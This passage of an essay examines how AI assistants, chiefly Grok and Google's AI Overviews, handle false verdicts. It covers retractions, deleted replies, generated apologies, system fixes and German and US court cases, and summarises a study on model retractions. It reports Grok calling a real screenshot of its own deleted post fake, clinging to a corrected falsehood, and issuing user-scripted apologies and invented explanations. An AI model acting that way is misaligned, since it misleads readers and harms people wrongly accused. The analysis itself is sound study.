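The third premise describes how Grok behaved in these cases, and xAI could change that behavior. X already stores Grok's replies. xAI could keep a list of withdrawn verdicts and have the model check it before answering another question about the same post. Reversals on the list would then affect later replies. The cases of the two Gaza photographs suggest that no such list was working in the summer of 2025.

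I think a chatbot's reversal can correct an error for people who read the thread where it appears, but doesn't by itself withdraw the verdict anywhere else.

 Even that much depends on the new reply being right, which the one about the Capitol wasn't.

A reversal also doesn't reliably show that the first answer was wrong. Musk complained in July 2025 that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", and a model that yields to any user who objects will abandon true answers as well as false ones. Grok can also stick to a false answer when corrected. In March 2026 it told users that a real video of burning drainage canals in Tehran showed a 2017 wildfire in California. Users added notes and posted footage of the California fire for comparison. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, publicly told Grok to "revise your understanding based on the Community Note". RTÉ reported that Grok replied that it had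 checked its sources again and that the clip still matched the California fire.

### How often models take back an answer unprompted

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested whether language models retract wrong answers without a user challenging them. They counted a response as a retraction if the model immediately acknowledged that the answer it had just given was wrong, whether or not it went on to find the right one.

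The researchers used two kinds of question that models often get wrong. They asked for a person with a given profession and birthplace, such as a politician born in New York City, or they named a celebrity's parent and asked for that parent's child. If a model answered "Hillary Clinton" to the politician question, they asked it separately where Clinton was born. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies to such checks contradicted it, to ensure that the model had the knowledge to catch the mistake. Then they gave the model its original question and answer and let it continue writing.

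The main tests used three small models, with seven or eight billion parameters each. *Retraction recall* is the share of wrong answers that a model took back:

| Model | Profession and birthplace | Celebrity's child |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| Olmo2 7B | 13.2% | 1.5% |

The models seldom retracted an answer, but 77% to 99% of the answers they did retract were wrong. Llama often ended its response right after giving a name, so it had no chance to retract. When the researchers added the word "is" after the answer, which forced the model to continue, its retraction recall rose from 26% to 57% on the birthplace questions. Adding the word made almost no difference on the celebrity questions.

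Yang and Jia then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to separate right answers from wrong ones on unrelated quiz questions. On the models' own answers, the probe was poor at detecting which were correct but much better at predicting which ones the model would retract. Yang and Jia call what the probe measures the model's "momentary belief". When a model did not retract a mistake, the probe tended to classify the answer as correct, even though the same model contradicted that answer in a separate conversation.

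To find out whether the signal caused the retractions, the researchers changed it directly. Pushing it towards "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70% of their answers, and pushing it towards "correct" reduced retractions to almost none. But pushing it towards "incorrect" didn't make the models better at picking out wrong answers. On the birthplace questions, where half of the answers were right, about half of the retracted answers were right.

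Training worked better. After Yang and Jia fine-tuned Llama on examples of right and wrong answers, it retracted 85% of its wrong answers to the birthplace questions. But it also retracted more correct answers, and the share of its retractions that were justified fell from 90% to 78%. This is a problem for a fact-checker because retracting a correct verdict also misleads people.

These figures are weak evidence of how often current assistants would retract. A larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, retracted 53% of its wrong answers to the birthplace questions. Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and, they note, often change course while doing so. That can prevent a false verdict, but only before the reply appears. Once Grok has posted, the model has stopped running and won't reconsider unless somebody prompts it again.

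Yang and Jia's models, when asked a separate question, gave a fact that contradicted their earlier answer. An operator such as xAI could therefore have a model automatically recheck popular replies a few minutes after posting them. The experiment can't show how many errors this would catch, because the researchers kept only the mistakes that a separate question exposed.

### An apology on request

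In early January 2026, several news organizations reported that Grok had apologized for generating a sexualized image of two young girls. The text expressed deep regret, called the incident "a failure in safeguards" and added that xAI was reviewing the matter. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) pointed out that a user had asked Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened".

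Another user asked for "a defiant non-apology", and Grok produced one that dismissed the image as "just pixels". User Mag, a newsletter about online culture, found that some of Grok's other replies expressed remorse, while many doubled down.

Some headlines nevertheless treated the generated text as a statement. Reuters' *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of ‘minors in minimal clothing’* (2026) relied on Grok's posts to report that improvements were under way. Reuters later changed its headline. The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* lists similar stories from Newsweek and from CNBC, which reported that Grok was "urgently fixing" the problem. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reported that xAI itself had been silent for days. Techdirt wrote five days after Grok's supposed promise that nothing had changed.

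A company's admission is informative because executives usually check what happened before they accept blame, and customers and courts can hold them to it afterwards. Grok's apology required no effort from xAI and did not commit the company to anything. Its wording depended on what the user had requested, so a request for an apology over something that never happened might well have produced an equally sincere-sounding response.

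The apology described a real incident, and generated replies can be accurate. But the sentence about xAI's review was a claim about what people inside the company were doing, and readers had no reason to think that Grok had any information about this.

Explanations of an error's cause have the same weakness. In August 2026 Grok falsely accused Musk of a serious crime and called for his killing. When asked to explain, it blamed prompt injection, the planting of text that a model follows as an instruction. The explanation was plausible because, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026), users had put the inflammatory text in their own profiles and Grok had repeated it. The Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026) reported that Grok also said the accusation was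 a system error and had no evidence behind it.

That reply withdrew the accusation more clearly than "If I said" did, and its explanation of the error may well be correct. But such an explanation should come from someone who has examined the system's logs, and a fluent reply doesn't show that anyone has. The European fact-checkers' code requires members to explain how a substantial error came about, and a generated guess wouldn't satisfy that rule even if it happened to be right.

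Later that month, Grok's website began sending some users paragraphs of gibberish. Grok's account on X apologized for what it called a rare, temporary glitch and added that xAI's official status page showed no incidents. xAI itself didn't answer a request for comment, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Сизов (2026) in *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці*.

### Deleting the reply

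On 6 July 2025 a user asked Grok whether there was evidence that Musk had interacted with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Grok answered in the first person, as if it were Musk, and described a brief visit to Epstein's home. The reply went viral. Grok posted a follow-up apologizing for "the slip" and explaining that it wasn't Musk. The original reply disappeared from Grok's account almost a day after it was posted.

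When users then asked Grok about screenshots of the missing post, it told one, "The screenshot is fake," and told another that the image was manipulated. Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts* (2025) had a screen recording proving that the post was real.

Grok may have denied the post because it could no longer find it, though nobody outside xAI can confirm that. The deletion also removed the easiest way to check the denial. People who had shared an accurate screenshot were publicly accused of forging it, a harm that the newsroom rule against silent changes is meant to prevent.

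Deleting a false reply stops new readers from finding it in the thread, but doesn't ensure that the next reply will be true. In March 2026, Grok said footage of a fire at Glasgow's Central Station showed the result of an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. That reply has since disappeared, but the broadcaster RTÉ found that Grok later said the footage showed a 2024 fire in a Tel Aviv apartment building. X didn't respond to RTÉ's questions.

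A deletion would count as a retraction only if the operator left a notice in its place. Grok's search could then also find the notice when a user asked about a screenshot of the deleted post.

### When the company speaks

xAI staff have sometimes explained publicly what went wrong. In February 2025 users noticed that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, Fortune (2025) reported. He said the company had reversed it once users pointed it out. This was an admission by an identifiable person with the standing to make it, although he gave much of the blame to an employee's previous job at OpenAI.

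In May 2025, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, and promised to publish Grok's prompts and stop employees from changing them without review (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*).

After Grok's antisemitic replies that July, it was harder to tell who was speaking. A post on Grok's account, where readers are used to seeing generated text, said that work was under way to remove the offensive replies. Czopek attributes the post to Grok, while RTÉ attributes it to xAI. A later apology was clearer. NewsNation's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* reported that, in the apology, xAI traced the problem to an update in code that feeds the @grok bot, separate from the language model. A company that wants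 people to recognize its corrections would do better to publish them under an employee's name or from an account that the model can't use.

All three statements dealt with faults that had affected many replies at once. None withdrew a particular false verdict, such as the one that had made MSNBC look dishonest. They show that xAI can explain an error publicly, but they don't include the kind of retraction a wrongly accused speaker would want.

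### Fixing the system

Most newspaper errors stay where they are printed, but an AI assistant can repeat an error to each new person who asks. Its operator therefore has to correct the published reply and also make a *system fix*, a change to the model, its instructions or its sources that stops the error from being repeated.

After President Biden withdrew from the 2024 election, Grok wrongly told users that the deadline to change the names on the ballot had passed in nine states. The chief election officials of five of those states sent Musk an open letter on 5 August asking him to fix the chatbot, AFP reported (*X's AI chatbot spread election misinformation, US officials say*, 2024).

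The officials said that Grok had repeated the falsehood for ten days before anyone corrected it. Fernando (2024) reports in *Elon Musk’s X changes Grok chatbot after states say it spread election misinformation* that by late August X had also changed Grok to show a link to Vote.gov, a government website, before its answers to election questions. The officials had asked for a different site but welcomed the change.

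Only paying subscribers could use Grok at the time, but the officials said the false deadlines had reached millions of people through posts on several social networks. The link to Vote.gov could help only people who asked Grok a new question, not voters who had seen a screenshot in July and still thought the Democrats had missed the deadline. Fernando mentions no notice to those voters, and X didn't respond to a request for comment.

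Apple used a blunter fix in January 2025, when it suspended its AI-written summaries of news alerts. iPhone users had seen one under the BBC's name with the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man charged with murdering a health-insurance executive, had shot himself. Turning off a feature is the surest way to stop its errors, but it also removes the accurate summaries and doesn't correct what people have already read.

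### Whether new evidence changes the answers

An assistant that searches the web may improve without a fix from its operator once somebody else publishes the right answer. Full Fact tested this by questioning chatbots before and after it published its fact-checks.

The answers often improved. Several models had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real, and all of them got it right after the article appeared. Grok also withdrew its claim that a council document proved preparations for a government office in Manchester had begun early. The models cited Full Fact's own articles in some other corrected answers.

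Of the 39 major errors that Full Fact listed, 33 came from the first round of questions and six from the second. Five of those six were earlier mistakes that at least one model repeated. Grok, for instance, still said that an AI-generated video of a protest over living costs was real. The sixth was new. Before publication, Grok had invented a quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. Afterwards it dropped the quotation but claimed that Mamdani wasn't the mayor.

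The test can't show how much of the improvement the articles caused, because it had no comparison group of claims without a published fact-check and a chatbot's answers can change from day to day anyway. OpenAI also objected that Full Fact had given the models links to posts, not the images themselves. Even so, the citations suggest that a published fact-check can act as a system fix, though an unreliable one that an outside charity paid for.

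Publishing a correction separately from the original mistake isn't enough. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, studied errors that official bodies had already corrected. The European Union, for example, corrects mistakes in its laws through separate notices called corrigenda. In one public dataset used to train legal AI models, 1,989 of the 2,082 corrected passages that Gracia could test (95.5%) still had the original error. In a random sample of 100, 46 errors changed something substantial, such as a figure or the law's scope. One French text said employers had to keep certain records for at least one year, but the corrected version said two.

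Gracia estimated that a large collection of scientific text used for training contained about 12,200 retracted papers, 79% of them with no mention of the retraction.

Gracia then asked five models 59 questions whose answers depended on a serious correction, without letting them search. In 57% of the 295 answers, the models gave neither the erroneous version nor the corrected one. Of the 127 answers that gave one of the two, 57 (45%) gave the erroneous version, which is close to what guessing would produce. Only one answer included an admission of not knowing.

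The models did little better when Gracia showed them both passages and asked which one applied, choosing the corrected passage 53% of the time. But when each passage had its date and a label identifying it as the original or the corrigendum, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time.

This doesn't prove that the uncorrected datasets caused the wrong answers. Gracia found that a model trained on the legal data showed no greater preference for the errors than the model it was based on. An AI model also did most of the reading and judging, and Gracia's company develops tools for this kind of measurement. The labels made the last test easy by identifying which passage was the correction.

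Still, the easy test resembles something an operator could do, which is to attach a label to the false reply. If Grok instead posts a correction several replies below a false verdict, a later search may return the verdict without the correction. A label would stay with the false reply, so readers and models that retrieved the reply would see the warning.

### A fix and a correction are separate duties

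A system fix protects people who haven't asked yet, while a public correction is for those who have already seen the error. Either can happen without the other:

| | The error stopped or the faulty instruction was removed | The error continued |
|---|---|---|
| **Company representative spoke publicly** | Instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump, 2025 | Video of burning canals in Tehran, 2026 |
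| **No company statement reported** | Ballot deadlines, 2024 | Photograph of the girl in Gaza, 2025 |

Bier publicly told readers that Grok was wrong about the Tehran video, but Grok kept giving the wrong answer. X changed Grok's answers about ballot deadlines but didn't tell earlier readers about the mistake.

The two duties also need different tests. To check a fix, an operator has to ask the question again in many forms. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War Content* (2026) found that Grok's answers about the war varied with the wording and language of the question. In Yang and Jia's experiment, Llama took back 46% of its wrong answers when the question began "Can you name" but only 6% when it ended "Just name one". A fix that works for a question in English may therefore fail when the question is asked in Persian. To check a correction, the operator has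 to find out whether people who saw the false verdict can see that it was wrong.

A person whom Grok has falsely called a liar needs both a fix that keeps Grok from repeating the accusation and a correction to show people who believed it. A court order to stop repeating a claim requires only the fix.

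## Complaints, replies and legal claims by people wrongly judged

When an assistant calls a true statement false, the person who made it often knows about the mistake before the operator does. When Grok misdated the Metropolitan Police's rally video, the police had a press office that could point out the error. If an assistant calls a shopkeeper's accurate post about a flooded street false, the shopkeeper may have photographs that prove the post is true but nobody to send them to.

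A *right of reply* entitles someone to answer a published statement where it appeared. The publisher can still stand by its version, so a reply isn't a correction. A *complaint* is a request that the publisher, or a body that supervises it, find that something was wrong and put it right. An *appeal* is a request for a second decision, preferably from somebody who didn't make the first. All three come after publication, unlike a fact-checker's duty to contact the speaker beforehand.

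### How they work in journalism

The right of reply is stronger in some countries than in others. German state press laws require a newspaper to print a reply from a person whom a factual claim directly concerns, in the same part of the paper and the same type as the claim. The person doesn't have to prove the claim wrong first. In the United States, the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates, ruling in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) that it interfered with editors' choice of what to publish. Under the IPSO code, member newspapers in Britain should give a fair opportunity to reply to significant inaccuracies when reasonably called for.

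IPSO normally accepts complaints within four months of publication and gives the newspaper up to 28 days to settle them. If the two sides can't agree, IPSO's complaints committee decides whether the newspaper broke the code and can require a correction. A person who loses can ask an independent reviewer to examine how IPSO handled the case, but the reviewer doesn't reconsider whether the article was accurate.

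A complaint about a fact-checking organization's verdict goes first to the people who gave it. If that fails, and the organization has signed the International Fact-Checking Network's code, a reader can report it to the network for breaking the code. But an organization can follow the code and still give a wrong verdict, so a wrongly judged speaker could lose this second complaint.

Meta's fact-checking programme, which ended in the United States in 2025, also had a disputes process. Meta labelled posts rated "false" and showed them to fewer people. The publisher could correct the post or dispute the rating, in either case by contacting the fact-checker that had issued it. If the fact-checker changed the rating, Meta lifted the penalty. Meta didn't rule on disputes itself, so fact-checkers decided appeals against their own ratings. That is a poor design for an appeal, but publishers at least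 knew whom to contact and that a successful appeal would lift the penalty.

### Telling an operator that its assistant is wrong

A speaker whom Grok wrongly judges on X can answer it in the thread, which is a kind of right of reply and a faster one than any newspaper offers. But nothing obliges X to show the answer to people who saw the verdict. Google's AI Overviews have no thread, so a person misjudged there has nowhere to reply.

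Operators also let people report bad answers. Readers can give a thumbs-down to an AI Overview or a ChatGPT answer, flag a Perplexity answer, and report a Grok reply through the same menu as any other post on X. A thumbs-down shows the company that somebody disliked the answer but doesn't commit the company to checking the claim or writing back.

OpenAI went a little further in its 2024 privacy policy, inviting people to request a correction if ChatGPT gave false information about them but warning that it might not always be able to make one. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires platforms such as X to acknowledge notices of allegedly illegal content and tell the sender what they decided. But calling a true flood report false usually breaks no law, so this requirement usually wouldn't cover it.

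A Munich publishing house and its subsidiary tried Google's complaint routes in early 2026. On 20 January, someone had searched for the name of the publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It had confused the publishers with unrelated companies.

The judgment, LG München I (2026), records what happened when the publishers complained. On 2 February their lawyers sent Google a letter and an email. Google answered the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. According to the publishers, a search on 10 February still produced much the same text. On 24 February, Google asked them for more information.

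Musk had a much more direct way to respond when Grok misjudged him in June 2025. A doctored screenshot on X appeared to show him insulting Katie Miller in a reply to her husband, Stephen Miller, a senior aide to President Trump. Grok told users that the post was real but deleted, according to The Independent's *Elon Musk calls out his own AI tool after embarrassing post*. This claim is hard to disprove because a deleted post and one that never existed look the same in a search. Musk publicly told Grok that he had never made the post. Most people whom Grok misjudges have neither his enormous audience nor his control of the company that runs it.

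### Campact v. xAI

Campact is a German association that runs political campaigns and is funded by private donations. On 6 August 2025, the @grok account replied to a German user with a list of organizations that supposedly depended on state money. It claimed that a high share of Campact's funding came from the federal government, and cited a television news programme and parliamentary reports.

On 23 September the Hamburg Regional Court barred xAI from repeating the claim, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The post was still online 48 days after it appeared.

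In brief reasons, the court in LG Hamburg (2025) held that, because the claim damaged Campact's reputation, xAI had to show that it was true. The company had a chance to respond and offered nothing, so the court treated the claim as false. It made no difference that an AI had written the post. Grok told users that its statements were based on facts, which gave people more reason to believe them, and xAI had adopted the statement by presenting it on its own account.

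An operator therefore can't easily advertise its assistant as factual and then ask a court to treat the answers as mere machine output. But Campact's victory is a weak test of that principle, since xAI didn't argue its side. The order was also a preliminary injunction, which quickly protects someone's rights until a court can examine the dispute fully, and xAI could still challenge it. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* points out that the court took the case because this particular post was in German, aimed at German users and about a German association. The court didn't claim authority over everything Grok writes.

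According to heise online's *LG Hamburg*, Grok correctly answered after the order that taxes don't fund Campact. It added that misinformation on the subject was going around, but didn't mention that it had spread some itself. It confirmed the court order only when asked.

### Why the Munich court held Google responsible

Google did fight the Munich publishers' case, so the court had to answer its arguments in the judgment of 28 May 2026. Google relied on rulings by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, that protect ordinary search engines. A search engine can't check every page it links to, so it normally has to act only after somebody points out an obvious violation.

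The Munich court gave several reasons for treating AI Overviews differently:

1. The overview had its own wording and structure. It answered "Yes", listed the signs of the supposed scam and advised readers what to do.
2. It made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The first source it cited, an article by a law firm, didn't mention the publishers.
3. Google introduced the system, and only Google can influence its algorithms, so Google has to answer for what it produces.
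4. Google can check an overview by comparing it with the pages behind it, without contacting the people who wrote them.
5. People can use the internet without AI Overviews. The higher court had protected search engines partly because people couldn't find their way around the internet without them.
6. The publishers would otherwise have had no effective remedy. They couldn't sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the false claims.

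Google's lawyers also argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can follow the links to check. The court replied that a speaker is liable for a false statement even if listeners could have disproved it. German press law already applied this principle to headlines, because many people read the front page but not the article. The overview made sense on its own and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that overviews would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

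That reasoning applies at least as well to Grok's public replies, since most don't name or link to a source readers could check.

The court didn't need to decide whether an operator has to check an overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had complained by email and through the form, and Google still hadn't compared the overview with its sources. Google said the text no longer appeared, but the court found this insufficient because Google hadn't signed an undertaking with a penalty for breaking it, and its algorithms might produce the same claims again. Grok's return to its earlier error about the photograph of the girl in Gaza shows that this is a reasonable worry.

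The publishers won only part of their case. The court rejected their objection to a claim that they worked with a debt-collection agency, because the claim wasn't damaging enough to require Google to prove it and the publishers hadn't proved it false. It also refused to ban a sentence that neither overview contained.

The ruling is unusual mainly for its legal theory. Vetrugno (2026) observes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the falsehood itself was ordinary. According to PPC Land (2026), a Frankfurt court had accepted in September 2025 that an incorrect AI Overview could be unlawful, but dismissed the case because the summary turned out not to be false.

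Google called the Munich case one of "specific and narrow errors" and said it planned to appeal (So, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, June 2026). No appeal decision had been reported by early December, so other courts may still take a different view.

### Notice and fault in the United States

The German injunctions didn't depend on whether the operator was at fault. In the United States, a defamation plaintiff has to prove fault, and a complaint can supply some of the evidence.

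A private person usually has to show that the publisher was negligent. A public figure has to show *actual malice*, which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. It doesn't require spite. Suppose Grok falsely says on Monday that a mayor took a bribe, the mayor's lawyer sends xAI proof on Wednesday, and Grok repeats the accusation on Friday. The mayor would struggle to show that anyone at xAI knew Monday's reply was false, but would have a better case over Friday's.

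Even then, the mayor would have to prove that the people responsible for Grok's output knew, not just that the company had received a letter. Many false verdicts wouldn't support a lawsuit at all, because defamation law protects reputations. Wrongly telling someone that their population figure is out of date, for example, hardly harms their reputation.

*Walters v. OpenAI* was the first of these cases to reach a judgment on the evidence. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued after a journalist received a ChatGPT answer falsely stating that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. As Adams (2026) summarizes in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the court found that, given the warnings and the circumstances, a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. Walters also had no evidence that anybody at OpenAI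 could have known that this answer would probably be false. It wasn't enough that the company knew ChatGPT's answers were sometimes made up.

Warnings helped OpenAI in Georgia, but a similar argument failed for Google in Munich, where the court found no warning in the overview itself. The Georgia case also differed because the journalist hadn't believed what he read. Someone who sees a confident verdict from Grok in another person's thread is more like the reader the Munich judges had in mind.

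Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, has a stronger argument about notice. His complaint alleges the following sequence:

- In December 2023 he posted on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, that its chatbot Bard was spreading falsehoods about him. An employee contacted him the same day.
- In February 2024 the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned.
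- On 31 July and 12 August 2025 he sent letters that reached Google's legal department.
- Between 14 August and 17 October, Google's AI produced 22 false statements about him, including invented criminal convictions.

Google asked the Delaware Superior Court to dismiss the case, and Judge Adams refused on 24 July 2026. She noted that courts have allowed a refusal to retract as evidence of actual malice, and that Google might have known about the falsehoods and done nothing about them. Google doesn't contend that the statements are true.

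This isn't a finding that Google did anything wrong, because at this stage the judge had to assume that Starbuck's allegations were accurate, and she hadn't seen the letters. Some of the allegations are odd. Starbuck says that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him and to having given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. A chatbot's account of its makers' intentions is no better evidence than Grok's explanations of its own errors. Adams called the theory "sensational" but wouldn't rule it out before the parties had exchanged evidence.

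Starbuck had earlier sued Meta because its chatbot falsely said that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He later dropped the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The two sides had settled in August 2025, so no court decided whether Meta was liable.

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, probably has a better chance than either man. It sued Google in March 2025 over AI Overviews that falsely claimed the state's attorney general had sued Wolf River. Sales staff had noticed customers cancelling contracts, and PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that some of them blamed what they had found on Google. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even after Wolf River's chief executive explained that the claim was false.

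The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) calls the case much stronger than earlier ones, because Wolf River doesn't appear to be a public figure and seems able to prove its losses. The company put those losses at $24.7 million for 2024 alone. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. No ruling on whether Google is liable has been reported since.

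### Retraction statutes

Many American states give publishers a financial reason to correct themselves. Under section 48a of California's Civil Code, a person has 20 days after learning of a libel in a news publication to send a written demand for a correction. If the publisher prints one within three weeks, about as conspicuously as the original, the plaintiff can claim only for financial losses. Otherwise, the plaintiff can also claim for a damaged reputation and hurt feelings.

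A law like this rewards a prompt and visible correction, which is often what a wrongly judged person wants most. But California's statute covers news publications and broadcasters. To benefit from it, xAI would have to persuade a court that Grok's account is a news publication, and it might not want to make that argument if it preferred to describe Grok as a tool.

### Correcting personal data

People in the European Union can also use data-protection law. Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles individuals to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected without undue delay, and a company normally has to respond to a request within a month. The person doesn't have to show that their reputation was damaged or that the company was at fault. Only human beings have this right, though, and the Munich court didn't apply the GDPR because the publishers were companies.

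The right also fits a false verdict better when the verdict is plainly information about a person, such as "She was convicted of theft." A verdict such as "The figure in her post is wrong" is mostly about the figure, although it may imply something about her honesty.

Correcting data is harder when a model generates it anew each time, because the developer has to fix the system, not just edit an entry. In April 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data-protection authority about ChatGPT, which kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI had refused to correct the date and said it couldn't.

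Article 19 of the GDPR comes closest to requiring a notice to past readers. A company that corrects personal data must tell each recipient to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It is doubtful whether everyone who scrolled past a public reply counts as a recipient, and X could well argue that contacting them all would be disproportionate. That argument would be weaker for people who had liked or reposted the reply, because X already messages people who liked or reposted a post that later gets a Community Note.

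### What a court order tells past readers

Neither German order required the operator to tell anybody that it had been wrong:

| Case | Result so far | What it does for people who read the error |
|---|---|---|
| Campact v. xAI | xAI may not repeat the claim | Nothing |
| Munich publishers v. Google | Google may not repeat most of the claims | Nothing |
| Walters v. OpenAI | OpenAI won | Nothing |
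| Wolf River v. Google | Back in state court | No ruling yet |
| Starbuck v. Google | The judge refused to dismiss the case | No ruling yet |

Whether a court will order a retraction depends partly on the type of proceeding. German courts can order a publisher to retract a statement proved false, but they don't normally do so in a preliminary injunction, because the publisher couldn't take the retraction back if it won the full case. American courts generally award money and leave the publisher to decide what to print. In either country, a plaintiff who wants a public correction may do better to negotiate one in a settlement.

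By the time of the Munich judgment, a search for the shop and the word "scam" produced a different overview, which warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company of a similar kind. The warning protects new readers, but it doesn't mention that Google had confused the two itself. A customer who saw the January overview and decided not to order would have to repeat the search to see the new one.

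## Which practices should carry over to AI assistants

Most false verdicts will never reach a court, so whether operators owe past readers a correction is mainly a moral question. The argument that they do goes like this:

1. Anyone who publishes a false verdict on another person's statement owes a correction to the people it misled.
2. This duty comes from publishing the verdict, not from being human or being a journalist.
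3. An operator publishes its assistant's public verdicts.
4. The operator is able to correct them.
5. So an operator owes a correction when its assistant gives a false public verdict.

The argument starts from ordinary morality. If you tell your neighbours that a shopkeeper lied about a flooded street and then see photographs of the flood, you should tell them you were wrong. You should try harder to correct the mistake if you told the whole town, or if the shopkeeper is losing customers over it. Each premise faces a serious objection.

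### Users can ask again

Unlike a newspaper reader, someone who doubts a verdict from Grok can tag it again and get a new answer in about a minute. If xAI has fixed the error by then, the new answer will be right, so a separate correction might seem unnecessary.

But a confident verdict gives people no reason to ask again. In *Asking Grok*, 76.8% of users had asked Grok only one thing. The study used a random sample of replies, so it will have missed other questions from some of these users, but few users seem to question Grok repeatedly. Many people who read a popular verdict never asked anything themselves. Asking again can also bring the error back, as it did with the photograph of the girl in Gaza. And someone Grok has misjudged gains little from strangers being able to check its answer.

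### A disclaimer is enough

In *You know nothing, Grok*, the Indian fact-checking outlet Alt News asked Grok whether people could depend on it for fact-checks, and it replied that it was "not a fully dependable standalone source". One could argue that newspapers owe corrections because readers trust reporters to have checked their facts, whereas an operator that warns people about its assistant has not promised that its answers have been checked.

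A general warning, though, doesn't identify which verdict was false. *Asking Grok* recommends clearer disclaimers because Grok usually answers before any human has checked the post. That is sensible while nobody knows whether the verdict is right, but once xAI knows that Grok misdated a video, telling people that "Grok can make mistakes" is no longer adequate.

It also doesn't matter much that a machine wrote the verdict, because the company that chose to publish it is responsible for correcting it and apologizing. Reuters, for example, withdraws false alerts that its software sent automatically.

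### A reply is only conversation

Nobody expects a printed correction when a friend gets a date wrong over dinner. Grok's replies are more like that conversation than like an article, because they are short, somebody asked for them, and most reach very few people.

Unlike a remark at dinner, xAI's verdicts stay on a public page under the company's name, where strangers can find and screenshot them. xAI chose to post them publicly, although it could send them privately, as it already does when a user presses the button for a private chat. The Hamburg court treated one such public reply as xAI's own statement.

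The objection still holds for most replies. When a friend notices the mistake about the date, a quick "sorry, it was 2019" is enough. A false verdict that 20 people saw and hurt nobody needs only a label on the reply. An assistant still has a duty to correct conversational replies, but the correction can be very small.

### There are too many errors

An operator could argue that it has no duty to correct errors at the rate its assistant makes them, because doing so is impossible. Renault and colleagues counted 1,555,275 requests to Grok and Perplexity combined from February to September 2025, or about 6,400 a day. If 5% of the answers were clearly wrong, there would be about 320 errors a day.

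The 62 European organizations that Brautović and colleagues examined published 490 corrections in 21 months, a total the two assistants would pass in a day and a half.

The assumed 5% error rate may be too low. Grok and Perplexity directly contradicted each other on about one post in seven, which suggests an average error rate of at least 7% if those posts had clear answers. The objection would have some force if an editor had to investigate every error and write a note about it.

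An operator doesn't have to treat every error alike, however. It could give human attention to verdicts that many people saw and verdicts that could hurt a named person. The available figures give a rough idea of how many there would be:

- **Widely seen replies.** Mei and colleagues found a mean of 147 views per reply. At most 14.7% of replies can then have had 1,000 views or more, because a larger share would push the mean above 147 even if nobody had seen the rest.
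- **Possible accusations.** Wack and Warren classed 5.5% of the posts that people asked Grok about as concerning crime, law or safety.
- **Disputed quotations.** In the same study, 4.6% of the answered requests were about whether somebody had really said something.

Applied to 6,400 requests a day, these shares give the following:

| Group | Requests a day | Errors a day, if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
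| All requests | 6,400 | 320 |
| Replies with at least 1,000 views | 940 at most | 47 at most |
| Posts about crime, law or safety | 350 | 18 |
| Disputed quotations | 290 | 15 |
| Total needing human attention | 1,580 at most | 80 at most |

The ranking filters out at least three-quarters of the errors. It is crude because many posts about crime accuse nobody, and some posts about politics accuse someone by name. False verdicts may also draw larger audiences than the average reply.

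Finding the errors would take more work than correcting them, because a false verdict looks like a correct one. An operator could have a second model recheck all 1,580 answers. If that model disagreed with one in five, as Perplexity's did with Grok's clear verdicts, people would have to settle a little over 300 disputes each day. At half an hour each, that is about 160 hours of work, or eight-hour shifts for 20 people.

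The workload has grown since. Wack and Warren's 47,899 requests were a 10% sample from two months, which implies about 8,100 a day to Grok alone in early 2026. The counts cover only requests in English or containing certain English phrases, and English made up just under half of the prompts in *Asking Grok*. Adjusting for the growth and for other languages would bring the shift to about 50 people. That is a real expense, but a company that trains frontier AI models could probably afford it.

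The remaining errors, about 240 a day based on the original figures, could get an automatic label. Since nobody would have reviewed them, the label should be worded modestly, such as "Grok gave a different answer when it checked this again", and link to the new answer.

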